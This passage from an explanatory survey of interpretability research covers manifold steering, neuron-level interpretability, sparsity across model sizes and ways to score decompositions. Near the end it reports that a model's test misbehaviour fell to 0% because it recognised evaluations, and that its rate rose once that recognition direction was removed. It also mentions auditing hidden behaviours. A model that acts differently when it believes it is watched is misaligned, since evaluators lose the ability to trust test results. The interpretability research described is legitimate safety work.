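On average, the curved path was 2.8 times better. Along it, probability moved smoothly from one value to the next, whereas on the straight path it jumped between values that aren't adjacent. The researchers also searched for activation vectors that would make the outputs change in the natural order. The paths they found followed the fitted curve more closely than straight lines did, with an R² of 0.75–0.78 on three tasks and 0.47 on ages.

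The "2.8 times better" result is real, but both paths have the same endpoints, so the curve mainly helps someone who wants the states between them. In these tasks, the answers are also the concept's values, so their correct order is obvious. Wurgaft and colleagues leave refusal, sycophancy and persuasion to future work, and it is unclear what the values along a curve would be for such concepts.

Another 2026 method, from *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (Oozeer, Raval and colleagues), does not use labelled averages. It treats steering as a search for the shortest path under some definition of distance, with the straight line as one special case. The method reliably reached the target on all four tasks of a similar benchmark, but its paths were more natural than its competitors' only on tasks with fewer possible answers.

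### A ring or seven points?

A smooth curve through seven averages doesn't show that the points between them mean anything. Engels and colleagues had some evidence that they do. In Mistral, "very early on Monday" moved the activity slightly towards Sunday, and "very late" moved it towards Tuesday. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) tested the idea more thoroughly, mainly in Llama 3.1 8B, and concluded that the days behave like seven separate states arranged in a circle.

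Wurgaft and colleagues had steered at layer 28 of 32, where a change in activity affects the output fairly directly. When Gupta and colleagues moved the activity around the ring at layer 2, the output hardly changed near each day and changed rapidly between days. They also found that small changes at layer 2 affected layer 28 least at the seven days, and that these stable regions extended inwards and outwards from the ring like spokes.

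They then looked for something that might occupy the gaps between days on the ring. Time of day, the obvious candidate, varied almost entirely outside the ring's plane. Clock times moved the activity around the ring by at most 6.3 degrees, about as far as irrelevant phrases such as "notably dusty" did, while neighbouring days were 44–60 degrees apart. Steering halfway to the next day changed the time at which the model predicted a train would depart by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large change along a direction for "early" or "late" outside the plane changed it by one to two hours.

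When a sentence was uncertain about the day, such as whether a flight leaves on Monday or Tuesday, the activity mostly stayed near one day's spoke rather than falling between the two. It moved towards the centre as the sentence became less certain. Days in ordinary web text didn't fill the gaps either. The preceding words shifted all seven days together, and after the researchers subtracted this shared shift, seven distinct clusters remained.

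Gupta and colleagues caution that low sensitivity isn't yet an established sign of a natural state, and that the scores for the day names explain part of the pattern. Days also have seven discrete values, which makes gaps unusually likely. The result doesn't necessarily hold for character counts, where there are averages for 150 closely spaced values and the model's estimates of neighbouring counts overlap.

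### What each shape captures

The chunks of Wu and colleagues add a third option, a ball around the mean of a recurring pattern. The three suit different kinds of concept:

| Shape | What it captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | A contrast between two groups, or a strength that varies by degree | Values that loop round, and side effects where the activity bends away from the line |
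| Ball around a mean | A recurring state, including one that only some of the units share | Degrees of strength, and how one state relates to another |
| Manifold | The order of many values and the distances between them | Whether the gaps between observed values mean anything |

The days of the week don't fit any of these descriptions perfectly. Seven balls would represent them as separate states, but balls large enough to include most occurrences would overlap in the plane of the ring. In the web text, occurrences of the same day were typically about 0.65 of the ring's radius from their average, while the averages of neighbouring days were 0.90 apart. To separate the balls, an investigator would first have to remove the effect of context, and would still need the circle to see that Tuesday comes after Monday.

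In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) propose treating activity as a sum of points on several manifolds, with the linear hypothesis as the special case in which every manifold is a straight ray. They admit that the word "manifold" is partly convention and "partly hope", because nobody has shown that real activity meets the strict mathematical definition.

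In this picture, an SAE can represent a curve well in two ways. A small group of entries can span the curve's subspace and all be active at every point on it, or many entries can each cover a short stretch. Bhalla and colleagues found that SAEs tend to mix the two, so that parts of a curve have more entries than they need and no single entry reveals the overall shape. This may help explain why steering with one entry is often unreliable, since changing one entry alone pushes the activity off the curve. It may also explain why SAEs trained with different random seeds find different entries, since there are many equally good ways to divide a curve.

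Whether curvature makes networks harder to interpret depends on how much the investigator already knows. When a quantity has known values, such as a count or a date, the difficulty is mostly in finding the right tools, and the curve can even simplify the description. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, one curve replaces ten dictionary features that each respond to a range of counts. Gurnee and colleagues call the extra features a "complexity tax" on the interpretation.

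The problem is harder when nobody can list a concept's values in advance. Bhalla and colleagues look for curves without labels by grouping SAE entries according to which tend to be active together and which tend to exclude each other. Their method recovered known shapes from artificial data and found some new ones in a language model, but they consider it unreliable where entries respond to a mixture of things. In the line-breaking study, Gurnee and colleagues first tried probes and interventions alone and made little progress, because they were probing for quantities that the model doesn't represent cleanly. They found the curves only after using dictionary features to identify which quantities to look for.

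## Are single neurons as unreadable as was believed?

Character counts and days of the week form curves in the residual stream, but a single MLP neuron is a more natural unit to interpret than a single entry of the stream. Researchers first interpreted networks neuron by neuron, then moved to directions, dictionaries and other population methods, partly because most neurons seemed to make no sense. In the autumn of 2026, researchers at Goodfire and Anthropic concluded that neurons in current models are much easier to interpret than the field had assumed.

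### The evidence against neurons

The best-known polysemantic neuron, in the early image-recognition network InceptionV1, responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Almost no neurons in the network's last layer were easy to interpret.

Neurons in language models seemed no more readable. Nick Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), recalls two results from 2023. Anthropic scored the neurons of a small one-layer language model on a 14-point rubric, and the median neuron got 0, which meant the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. An OpenAI project that Cammarata had started used language models to explain neurons automatically. By its most generous measure, about 1.7% of the neurons were interpretable.

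Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* noted that researchers know exactly what simple arithmetic each neuron performs, but couldn't say why that arithmetic produces the network's behaviour. Superposition could explain this, because the mix of features sharing a neuron would be close to arbitrary and studying the neuron would tell you very little. Researchers therefore turned to SAEs.

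Neither of the 2023 numbers directly measured how many neurons have a meaning. A score of 0 means that a rater failed to find a hypothesis, and 1.7% is the share of neurons that one automatic method could explain with the models of the time. A one-layer model also has no earlier layers in which to build clean concepts. Some of the supposed evidence, such as the song-title "neuron" in BERT, wasn't about MLP neurons.

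### Cats, cars and "do it yourself"

Cammarata helped to find the original examples of polysemanticity and now thinks that he and others misread them. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, he concluded that the cat-and-car neuron responds to a V shape shared by cats and cars. Because any two kinds of picture share some shape, this explanation is better than coincidence only if it predicts something new. If it is correct, the neuron should respond to other Vs of the same size and ignore cats and cars photographed from angles that hide the V.

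In 2019 Cammarata and Chris Olah found a second example, more important for the theory, in a circuit (a set of connected components that perform one task) where a car feature spread into neurons that otherwise responded to dogs. They interpreted this as superposition, with the network storing the car feature in a combination of dog neurons so that later neurons could recover it.

Suppose that dogs activate one of two neurons at a time, while a car activates both. A later neuron that adds the two and subtracts 1.5 would be positive for cars and negative for dogs, so the network would have stored a third feature in two neurons. This requires the later neuron, but Cammarata reports that nothing in InceptionV1 reads the combination. That would make it like units 3 and 4 of the four-unit layer, whose information went unused. He also says that, to his knowledge, nobody has published a second circuit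 of the right shape.

Cammarata's most informative evidence comes from retraining the network. He attributes the incoherent last layer to faults in the architecture that made late layers overflow, and to weak tools for inspecting them. After he added ordinary improvements from later architectures, without changing the size or the training data, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Under superposition, a smaller network should mix more unrelated things. Instead, the small networks had coarser neurons, such as one for many kinds of car, and the larger ones had separate neurons for specific cars. *David Africa's Shortform* (Africa, 2026) summarises a related test in which Cammarata forced layers down to very few neurons, which still seemed interpretable.

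These experiments vary the factor that should matter according to the theory, which a collection of examples can't do. However, they depend on Cammarata's judgement of what is "easily interpretable". An image classifier is also a favourable case, because its last layer feeds into categories that people have already named.

For language models, Cammarata explains most of the remaining polysemanticity by what he calls recursive generalization. A neuron starts by detecting one thing and extends to related things during training, each of which can lead to more. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Its triggers would seem unrelated to someone who hadn't seen how each led to the next during training.

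A chain of three or four associations can connect almost any two things, so the idea explains something only where the intermediate steps occurred in that order. Cammarata says he has watched this happen in training wherever he has looked. The history matters less to an investigator who wants to use the neuron as a warning signal, because they need to know everything it responds to now, however naturally those responses developed.

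### What 90% of poles means

In many recent language models, a neuron computes two weighted sums of the incoming vector, a gate g and a second sum u, and multiplies them after passing the gate through a smooth version of the rectifier called SiLU:

a = SiLU(g) × u, where SiLU(g) = g / (1 + e⁻ᵍ)

The activation a can be strongly positive or strongly negative:

| Gate g | Second sum u | Activation a |
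|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 5.7 |
| 3 | −2 | −5.7 |
| −3 | 2 | −0.28 |
| −3 | −2 | 0.28 |

The neuron then adds a fixed vector w, multiplied by a, to the residual stream. When the gate is open, the neuron can push the stream towards w or away from it, and we call these its positive and negative poles. A neuron with a plain rectifier has only the positive pole.

In preliminary audits of Alibaba's open model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and he does not yet understand the remaining 2–4%. He reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters.

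Saying that 90% of poles are clean is a weaker claim than saying that 90% of neurons are. If a neuron's two poles each have one job and the jobs are unrelated, the neuron is polysemantic but counts as two clean poles. Counting poles is still reasonable, because later layers receive opposite vectors from the two poles and can treat them differently.

The estimate also depends on how strong an activation must be to count. Cammarata describes a neuron for the *Titanic* that also activates, more weakly, for other voyages, steam engines and technology of the period. With a low threshold, it looks like a neuron for a loose cluster of topics rather than for one ship. Some of its activations seemed unrelated but occurred just before the word "boat", which the auditing tool had missed because it looked only at the preceding text. Counting only strong activations, Cammarata found that about 97% of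 the neurons in the sets he examined closely were not arbitrary mixtures, although those samples were small. He warns against taking any single score too seriously and calls the essay a working hypothesis.

Comparing 1.7% with 90% would therefore exaggerate the reversal. The models, the tools and the standard of success all changed at the same time.

### Removing the weak activations

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal et al., 2026), a more careful study that followed in November, examined Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This mixture-of-experts model divides the MLP in each layer into many smaller networks, called experts. A router chooses a few experts for each token, while a shared expert processes every token.

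The chosen experts have a total of 4,096 neurons in each layer. Tigges and colleagues kept the 320 with the strongest activations on each token and set the other 92.2% to zero, which raised the model's loss by 2.9%. Loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the correct next token. If the loss started at 2, for example, a typical p would fall from e⁻², or 13.5%, to about 12.8%.

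That change is small for so many deletions, but an average over ordinary text can hide damage to one ability. Tigges and colleagues describe restoring reasoning with "double-negative" activations, the small positive values in the last row of the table, where both sums are negative.

*Negative Pre-Activations Differentiate Syntax* gives a clearer example by zeroing only the negative values entering the nonlinear functions of a small set of neurons, which it calls Wasserstein neurons. Although these values produce weak activations, removing them made the model much worse at grammar. Doing the same to many more of the other neurons caused equal overall damage to the model's predictions, but it left grammar largely intact and hurt performance on other benchmarks more. Weak activity in a few neurons can therefore have a specific function.

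For most neurons, the strong activations seem to matter most. Tigges and colleagues found that neurons exert most of their influence above the 97th percentile of their activity and below the 3rd, or about 6% of the time. This would explain why many neurons looked so confusing, since an investigator who samples from the whole range sees mostly activations that have little influence.

To find out what the strong activations are for, the researchers traced which earlier neurons drove each one and which later neurons it affected. They then grouped activations with similar connections into modes. Most neurons have a single mode, or one with a far larger causal effect than the others. One neuron, for example, has a main mode for Colorado and a rare second one for tornadoes. Two texts with nothing obvious in common can belong to the same mode if the activations they produce have similar connections.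 Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are still genuinely polysemantic.

### Can a description predict a neuron?

Describing a neuron proves little unless the description predicts what the neuron does. Tigges and colleagues had AI agents experiment on neurons and write short descriptions of them, then tested the descriptions in several ways.

In the detection test, a judge model reads a description and a passage and decides whether the neuron fires there. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. This is an easy contrast because random text is rarely about ships. The description "ocean liners" would distinguish passages that activate the *Titanic* neuron from random ones, but it wouldn't explain why most other passages about liners don't activate it.

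Accuracy of 95% is also less useful when firing is rare. Suppose a neuron fires strongly in 100 of 100,000 passages and is silent in the rest, and the judge is right 95% of the time on both kinds of passage. The judge will correctly flag 95 of the 100, but it will also flag 4,995 passages where the neuron is silent. The neuron would fire strongly in fewer than 2% of the flagged passages.

The simulation test is more demanding. The researchers remove a neuron, which makes the model's predictions worse, and then put back activations that a model has guessed token by token from the description. The guesses recovered 73% of the most that such a restoration could recover. If removing a neuron raised the loss by 0.010 and a perfect restoration could undo 0.008 of that, a score of 73% would mean that the guesses undid about 0.0058, or 58% of the increase. The figure also applies only to strong activations.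 Still, this test is harder to pass by accident than detection. Heap and colleagues found that explanations can score well on a transformer with random weights, but putting guessed activity back can only help if the activity was useful to the model.

Finally, the agents used the descriptions to write new text that made the neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. The descriptions must therefore have captured something about what triggers the neurons. They may still have been too broad, since filling a text with obvious triggers would raise the activation even if the descriptions also covered things the neurons don't respond to.

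### What a neuron writes

Cammarata and Tigges mostly start from the texts that activate a neuron. Shone and Dunlap look at its output instead in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), which they worked on in a fellowship programme at Anthropic. A neuron can only add a multiple of one fixed vector to the residual stream, so its effect may be simple even when its triggers are not.

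One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires on a prompt about a password-cracking tool and on a prompt about the author of the fourth Gospel. It adds "John" to the residual stream in both cases, since the tool is called John the Ripper and the Gospel is attributed to John. An automatic description of when this neuron activates doesn't mention "John". The neuron is polysemantic when judged by its inputs, even though its output has a single function.

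Shone and Dunlap read a neuron's output vector with the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. In Elie's simple account in *J-space, open models*, one nudges the residual stream at some layer, records how the final layer changes, and averages over many positions and prompts to get a matrix J for that layer. Multiplying the neuron's output vector w by J predicts its typical effect on the final layer, and multiplying the result by the unembedding vectors shows which tokens the neuron makes more likely.

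A two-dimensional example shows the steps. Let J have rows (1, 0.5) and (0, 2), and let w be (−2, 1). Then Jw is (−1.5, 2). If the unembedding vector for "John" is (1, −1) and the one for "ship" is (1, 1), the dot products are −3.5 and 0.5. At its positive pole, this neuron lowers the score for "John" by 3.5. At its negative pole, it adds −w, which reverses the signs and raises the score for "John" by 3.5. The real neuron acts at its negative pole, since its gate is open only when the activation is negative.

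Because J is an average, it describes what a vector usually does, which may differ from what it does in a particular sentence. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, found that measurements at some positions are so noisy that they corrupt the average, and that an improved lens gave more reliable readings by discarding most of these measurements. Shone and Dunlap therefore checked their hypotheses by switching neurons off or moving the neurons' outputs to other layers. They had three main findings.

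A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. If superposition mixed "cat" and "car" in a neuron's output vector, the neuron would add both whenever it fired, even when the text contained only one of them. This seems to be rare. The test works best for concepts the model can put into words, because the J-lens expresses everything in tokens. A vector that carried part of a character count, for instance, might have no clear reading.

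The second finding is that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. Suppose a neuron in layer 10 adds a vector that promotes "John". If the same vector still promotes "John" when researchers add it in layer 20, the two layers share a code. Earlier work had suggested that representations change from layer to layer, so researchers would need a new dictionary for each. An approximately fixed code would let them directly compare neurons from different layers.

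Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons before the model got a fact wrong, so no single neuron stores the fact. But the neurons involved generally represented concepts related to it. The storage is distributed, as Hinton and colleagues described in 1986, yet the individual neurons have the "handles" they expected a distributed pattern to lack.

### Neurons as detectors and controls

In a companion article, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested whether this is useful in practice. They call a neuron a "context-gated steering vector" because it adds a fixed direction to the stream whenever its context occurs. The network has thus already learned many steering vectors and the conditions for using each one. For each task, a Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose neurons based on their descriptions, their J-lens readings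 and the passages that activated them most.

The chosen neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did. They generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. This is a good result for a method that needs no labels or extra training, but it also shows that reading a few neurons tends to miss information that a trained classifier can use.

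Shone and Dunlap also compared neurons before and after finetuning (further training on a narrower task), which helped an auditor find behaviours that researchers had deliberately hidden in a model. They also examined models that had supposedly unlearned hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity, and found that most of the unlearning methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. Such results require only enough readable neurons in the right places, whatever share of all neurons is clean.

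Some of this was known before Cammarata's essay. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a paper largely from the research organisation Transluce, had shown that MLP neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as SAE features do. The researchers used gradients to estimate each neuron's contribution to an output. For example, if a neuron's activation is 3 and the output rises by 0.2 for each unit of activation, its contribution is about 0.6. About 100 neurons were enough to control whether a verb agreed with its subject. The researchers also traced the circuit of neurons involved when the model had to go from a city to its state and then to the state's capital. One reply to Africa's summary pointed out that researchers can now trace circuits in the network itself without first training transcoders to imitate its layers.

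### Larger models need more neurons

Tigges and colleagues measured sparsity in one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a study posted on the forum LessWrong, repeated the measurement on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. It fixed the rise in loss at the same 2.9% and measured how many neurons each model has to keep on each token.

The share fell with size in all four families of dense models, which are models without separate experts. In Google's Gemma 3 family it fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the total number of neurons grew 36-fold over the same range, so the number needed on each token rose about 20-fold:

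| Family | Sizes | Neurons needed per token | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

Even when single neurons are readable, a large model has too many of them for the whole to be readable. At ten words per neuron, a full account of one token in the largest Gemma model would take almost three million words.

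The study doesn't show that individual neurons are hard to interpret. A larger model could need more neurons while each still has a single function, as in Cammarata's larger image networks, which had separate neurons for specific cars. Part of the increase also comes from the threshold, because a larger model has a lower loss and 2.9% of it is a smaller allowance. Cleanness in Cammarata's sense is a different property from sparsity in this study's sense. inneratom-ai plans a separate test of the 90% estimate.

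In mixture-of-experts models, an expert's neurons look very selective when tested only on the tokens that the router sends to that expert. But a neuron tested only on tokens from computer code can hardly respond to anything else. In two models, inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens into groups with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of their apparent selectivity therefore came from the sorting.

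The study has not yet tested whether this applies to the model that Tigges and colleagues used, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token. That model does look less sparse when the shared expert's neurons are counted. Tigges and colleagues kept all of those neurons, and including them raises the share of active neurons kept from 7.8% to about 18%. When inneratom-ai ranked all the neurons together, 12% were enough.

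### Doubts about the wider claim

testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, objects that the results depend on the choice of text. One reason to study a model's internals is to anticipate bad behaviour in unfamiliar situations, where reading the prompt isn't enough. The post therefore asks for tests on jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards), on gibberish, on rare tokens that make models behave strangely, and on patterns that a model can learn only from the prompt itself.

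This is a fair demand, given that Bolukbasi and colleagues found a different pattern for the same unit in each dataset. The agents' success at writing extreme examples partly meets it, but they wrote those texts to activate the neuron based on the role they had already attributed to it. A neuron that took on another role during a jailbreak would pass that test, and an investigator would still misinterpret it.

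Other researchers doubt that much follows from the findings, even if they are correct. According to *Media Monitor*, Chris Potts of Stanford University told MIT Technology Review that Cammarata's essay is little more than a hunch and doesn't make the underlying problems easier. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the overall view of interpretability. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, who thinks researchers understand only a tiny fraction of the best models, said the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture.

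Potts's remark applies more to the essay than to the November studies, which report interventions and numerical tests. Nanda's is harder to answer because it concerns what researchers could do with readable neurons. Goodfire also has a commercial stake in whether single neurons are readable. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI discussed acquiring Goodfire or working with it, and that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. Goodfire's stake makes the partly independent support from Transluce and Anthropic more valuable.

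### Superposition in the residual stream

Single neurons could be readable even if superposition occurs elsewhere in the network. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that a well-trained transformer at or near full capacity uses superposition to compress features in its residual stream but not in its MLP neurons.

The need for compression is much greater in the residual stream. The largest Gemma 3 model has about 1.3 million neurons, which all write to a stream of 5,376 entries. Even if every neuron represented only one feature, their output vectors could not all be perpendicular. The model would have to store many features in nearly perpendicular directions, as in the example of three features in two dimensions.

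Linsefors also argues that superposition everywhere would create too much noise. A little interference does no harm when a layer reads a feature once. But if a model also computed in superposition, each step would add errors to those it received. With an independent error of 10% at each of 30 steps, the total would be about 55% of the signal (10% × √30). The network could use some of its capacity to correct the errors, but Linsefors doubts that this would be worthwhile.

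The remaining argument comes from Goodfire's decomposition of weights into simple pieces. If the neurons were computing many more functions than there are neurons, the decomposition should have found more active pieces than neurons in the MLP layers, but it found fewer. This is indirect evidence from one small model, and the count depends on the method having found the right pieces.

A well-known toy model appeared to compute 100 rectifier functions with only 50 neurons, which suggested that neurons can compute in superposition. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* traced this success to an unintended feature of the set-up. A noisy residual stream mixed the inputs together, and the training targets contained the same mixture. By learning the mixture, the model did better than it could have by computing 50 functions separately. Its advantage grew with the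 size of the mixture and vanished when the mixture was removed. The result removes an apparent counterexample to Linsefors's view, but a finding about one toy model doesn't rule out computation in superposition in large models.

Language models probably store more facts than they have neurons, and the "John" neuron suggests how they can do this without superposition. It contributes to at least two facts, one about the Gospel of John and one about the password cracker John the Ripper, by adding the word "John", which both include. Other neurons distinguish the Gospel from the password cracker.

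### Parts of a population

On this evidence, readable neurons are the parts of a population description and can't replace it. For example, Llama adds months by combining the 28 neurons that Feucht and colleagues found, whose circles have different periods. A list of accurate descriptions of all 28 neurons would contain everything needed to work out this method, but it would not mention a circle.

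Some computation also takes place outside neurons, as when attention heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku count characters. If Linsefors is right, the residual stream is where superposition remains, so directions, dictionaries and manifolds will still be needed there. Even Tigges and colleagues identify a neuron's role by its connections to other neurons, and Cammarata concedes that it isn't yet known how much combinations of neurons matter.

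According to Africa's summary, the SAEs in Cammarata's work mostly found copies of existing neurons. If that holds in other models, investigators of MLP layers could often start a population analysis by grouping the network's own neurons instead of training an SAE. This would avoid part of Chughtai and Bushnaq's objection to SAEs, because the network's training, rather than a second fit to its activity, determines what each neuron computes.

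Wu and colleagues' chunks could benefit too. Population averaging selects units one at a time, so MLP neurons would suit it better than the residual-stream entries they used in LLaMA. Each unit in a chunk for "cheese" could then come with a description that researchers can test separately.

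## How much of a large model can be explained today?

The developers of a large language model can look up every weight and record every activation, but they cannot explain why those numbers lead to one answer and not another. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which builds such models, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that nobody knows at a precise level why a model chooses certain words, or why it occasionally makes a mistake when it is usually right.

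The usual explanation is that developers grow these systems more than they design them, as Alex Mallen of the safety organisation Redwood Research also told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Developers choose the architecture, the kind of data and the training algorithm, much as a gardener chooses a species and puts up a trellis, and the mechanisms then develop during training. Amodei notes that people likewise understand snowflakes and economies in principle but not in detail. Understanding in principle is still more than the term "black box" suggests. The theories of Saxe, Karkada and Shai provide this kind of understanding, because they predict how a network will arrange its activity without tracing how it reaches any particular answer.

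Amodei also wrote that Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model, and believed that even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more. By these figures, about 3% at most had been found. That percentage is uncertain because the billion is a guess and the 30 million depends on the size of the dictionary. Larger SAEs tend to split features into narrower ones. Researchers had mapped even less of how features interact. In one circuit he describes, "Dallas" triggers "Texas", and "Texas" and "capital" together trigger "Austin". Anthropic had traced a small number of such circuits, largely by hand, and expected a model to contain millions.

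### Less than 0.01% of what?

Jacob Hilton, a critic of Cammarata's essay, gave a far lower figure in October 2026. According to *Media Monitor*, he wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. The reported figure has no unit, so it is unclear what it measures. If Hilton meant weights, 0.01% of a trillion-weight model would be 100 million weights. If he meant features that someone has named, Amodei's numbers allow a share up to 300 times larger. If he meant behaviours that someone can explain from input to output, the percentage can't be calculated, because nobody has a list of all the behaviours.

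Hilton's own research uses a stricter standard than any of these. In *Miniature mathematical mysteries*, a talk from August, Hilton (2026) asks what it would mean to understand a frontier model's computation completely, and starts with models of dozens to hundreds of parameters. One model's task is to find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. Even these models can be remarkably hard to interpret in full. As a practical target, Hilton proposes estimating a model's average loss without running it on sample inputs, at least as accurately as sampling could with the same compute. Hilton calls such an estimate deductive.

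A smaller example is finding the larger of two numbers a and b, which equals b + ReLU(a − b). Suppose training produces b + 0.9 ReLU(a − b) instead, and a and b are random numbers between 0 and 1. The output is correct when a is smaller and too low by 0.1(a − b) when a is larger. The average of (a − b)² is 1/6, and half of that comes from the cases where a is larger, so the mean squared error is 0.01 × 1/12, or about 0.00083. This calculation needs only the weights and the distribution of the inputs. Running the network on 10,000 random pairs would take far more arithmetic and would typically give an answer about 2% off.

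With more units, the calculation has to follow how each unit's activity depends on the others, and it soon becomes unmanageable unless the investigator can use knowledge of the mechanism to simplify it. The target is therefore a reasonable test of understanding, and it doesn't rely on anyone's opinion of whether a label fits. However, a computer might pass the test with a long formula that no person could follow, and someone could know a good deal about a model that fails it. If models with fewer than 1,500 parameters are still "uninterpreted", to use the word in the talk's title, then almost nothing in a frontier model meets the standard. Hilton's 0.01% makes more sense as a way of expressing this than as a measurement.

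### Three ways to score a decomposition

Researchers who decompose a network's activity do have measurements, which show how much a description leaves out. For an SAE, the simplest is the variance explained:

variance explained = 1 − Σ‖h − ĥ‖² / Σ‖h − h̄‖²

Here h is an activation vector, ĥ is the SAE's reconstruction of it, h̄ is the average vector, and the sums run over many inputs. The score is 1 for perfect reconstruction and 0 for always outputting the average vector.

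The second measure is based on the model's predictions. The researcher inserts ĥ into the model in place of h, lets the later layers run, and records the loss. Then

loss recovered = (L₀ − L_SAE) / (L₀ − L)

where L is the normal loss, L_SAE the loss with the reconstruction inserted, and L₀ the loss when the researcher sets the layer's activity to zero.

For the third, the researcher asks how much compute it would take to train an ordinary model as weak as the one with the SAE inserted, and divides that by the compute that went into the original. This requires a scaling curve, which relates loss to training compute. Suppose that loss is proportional to C^−0.05, where C is the compute. Suppose also that the original model has a loss of 2.0, which rises to 2.2 with the SAE and to 10 with the layer at zero, and that the SAE's squared error is a tenth of the variance:

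| Measure | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 1 − 0.1 | 90% |
| Loss recovered | (10 − 2.2) / (10 − 2.0) | 97.5% |
| Compute for an equally weak model | (2.0 / 2.2)²⁰ | 15% |

The SAE looks nearly perfect on loss recovered mainly because L₀ is so high. A model with a whole layer set to zero can hardly predict anything, so almost any sensible replacement is a big improvement. If the comparison were with a cruder repair that gives a loss of 4, such as inserting the average vector, the SAE would score (4 − 2.2)/(4 − 2.0) = 90%. The SAE looks poor on the compute measure because further reductions in loss take more and more compute as models improve. On this curve, the last tenth of the loss took more than five sixths of the training compute, and many of the abilities that distinguish a strong model from a weak one presumably come from that last tenth.

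Variance explained has a different weakness, because an SAE can score over 90% and still miss a feature that the network relies on, such as the hard feature in the experiments by Lampinen and colleagues.

The compute measure depends heavily on the assumed scaling curve. If loss fell as C^−0.1 instead, the same SAE would score 39%. The measure also implies that the damage from an SAE resembles the weaknesses of a smaller model, but an SAE might wreck one ability and leave the others intact. Still, it is the only one of the three measures that compares the missing part with something people understand intuitively.

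OpenAI used this measure in 2024, when it reported that GPT-4 performed about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the compute when its activity was passed through an SAE. More recent decompositions have not clearly done better. With only its clearly important pieces, the weight decomposition by Braun and colleagues did about as well as their model had after 8% of its training. The same decomposition recovers 96% of the loss when measured against random guessing among 50,000 tokens, which has a loss of 10.8, so the contrast in the table also occurs in practice. Comparing the two methods is a bit unfair to Braun and colleagues, because they decomposed the whole network, while an SAE in one layer leaves every other layer unchanged. An SAE also describes a state but not how the network computed it.

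The neuron study by Tigges and colleagues looks much better. They accepted a 2.9% rise in loss when they removed the weaker activations, which corresponds to about 56% of the compute on the curve in the example. But they kept the real values of the strong activations, so their study tests how many neurons the model needs, not whether anyone can explain them.

None of the three measures tests an explanation. An SAE could score 100% on all of them even if every entry in its dictionary were unlabelled or mislabelled. The simulation test by Tigges and colleagues comes closer, because it depends on written descriptions of single neurons. Nobody seems to have run such a test on a whole large model, where errors in the guesses for one layer would carry into the next.

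### Google DeepMind gives up on full reverse-engineering

The mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind spent much of 2024 on SAEs and came to regret how it had measured progress. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) recall that they found designs with a better trade-off between sparsity and loss recovered, but couldn't tell how much the improvement mattered. A perfect reconstruction would have been extremely useful, but nobody knew how small the error of an imperfect SAE had to be for it to be useful, or what one could safely do with an SAE with a given error.

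The researchers learned more from trying to use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) for specific tasks. They had expected a classifier built from a few interpretable SAE features to work better on unfamiliar data than an ordinary probe, but it mostly didn't. Using SAEs to remove knowledge from a model also worked poorly. SAEs were better at finding things nobody had thought to look for, such as signals for whether a model knows facts about a person or place, or signs that it plans ahead. When the researchers already knew what they were looking for, building a dataset for it worked better. The team therefore gave SAEs a lower priority but did not call them useless.

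*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) also announced a broader change. The team had stopped trying to reverse-engineer networks completely, and would instead choose practical problems and judge a method by whether it helped to solve them. One reason was that SAE errors showed no sign of going away, and another was that backup routes inside models make the results of interventions hard to interpret. Models had also begun to work in long chains of reasoning with many calls to outside tools, so a full explanation would have to cover far more than one pass through the network.

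On existing tests, the misbehaviour rate of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had dropped to 0%, apparently because the model had become good at recognising when it was being tested. Anthropic's researchers found a direction for this recognition, and when they subtracted it from the model's internal activity, the rate rose to about 8%. They had derived the direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and directions from sparse autoencoders did no better.

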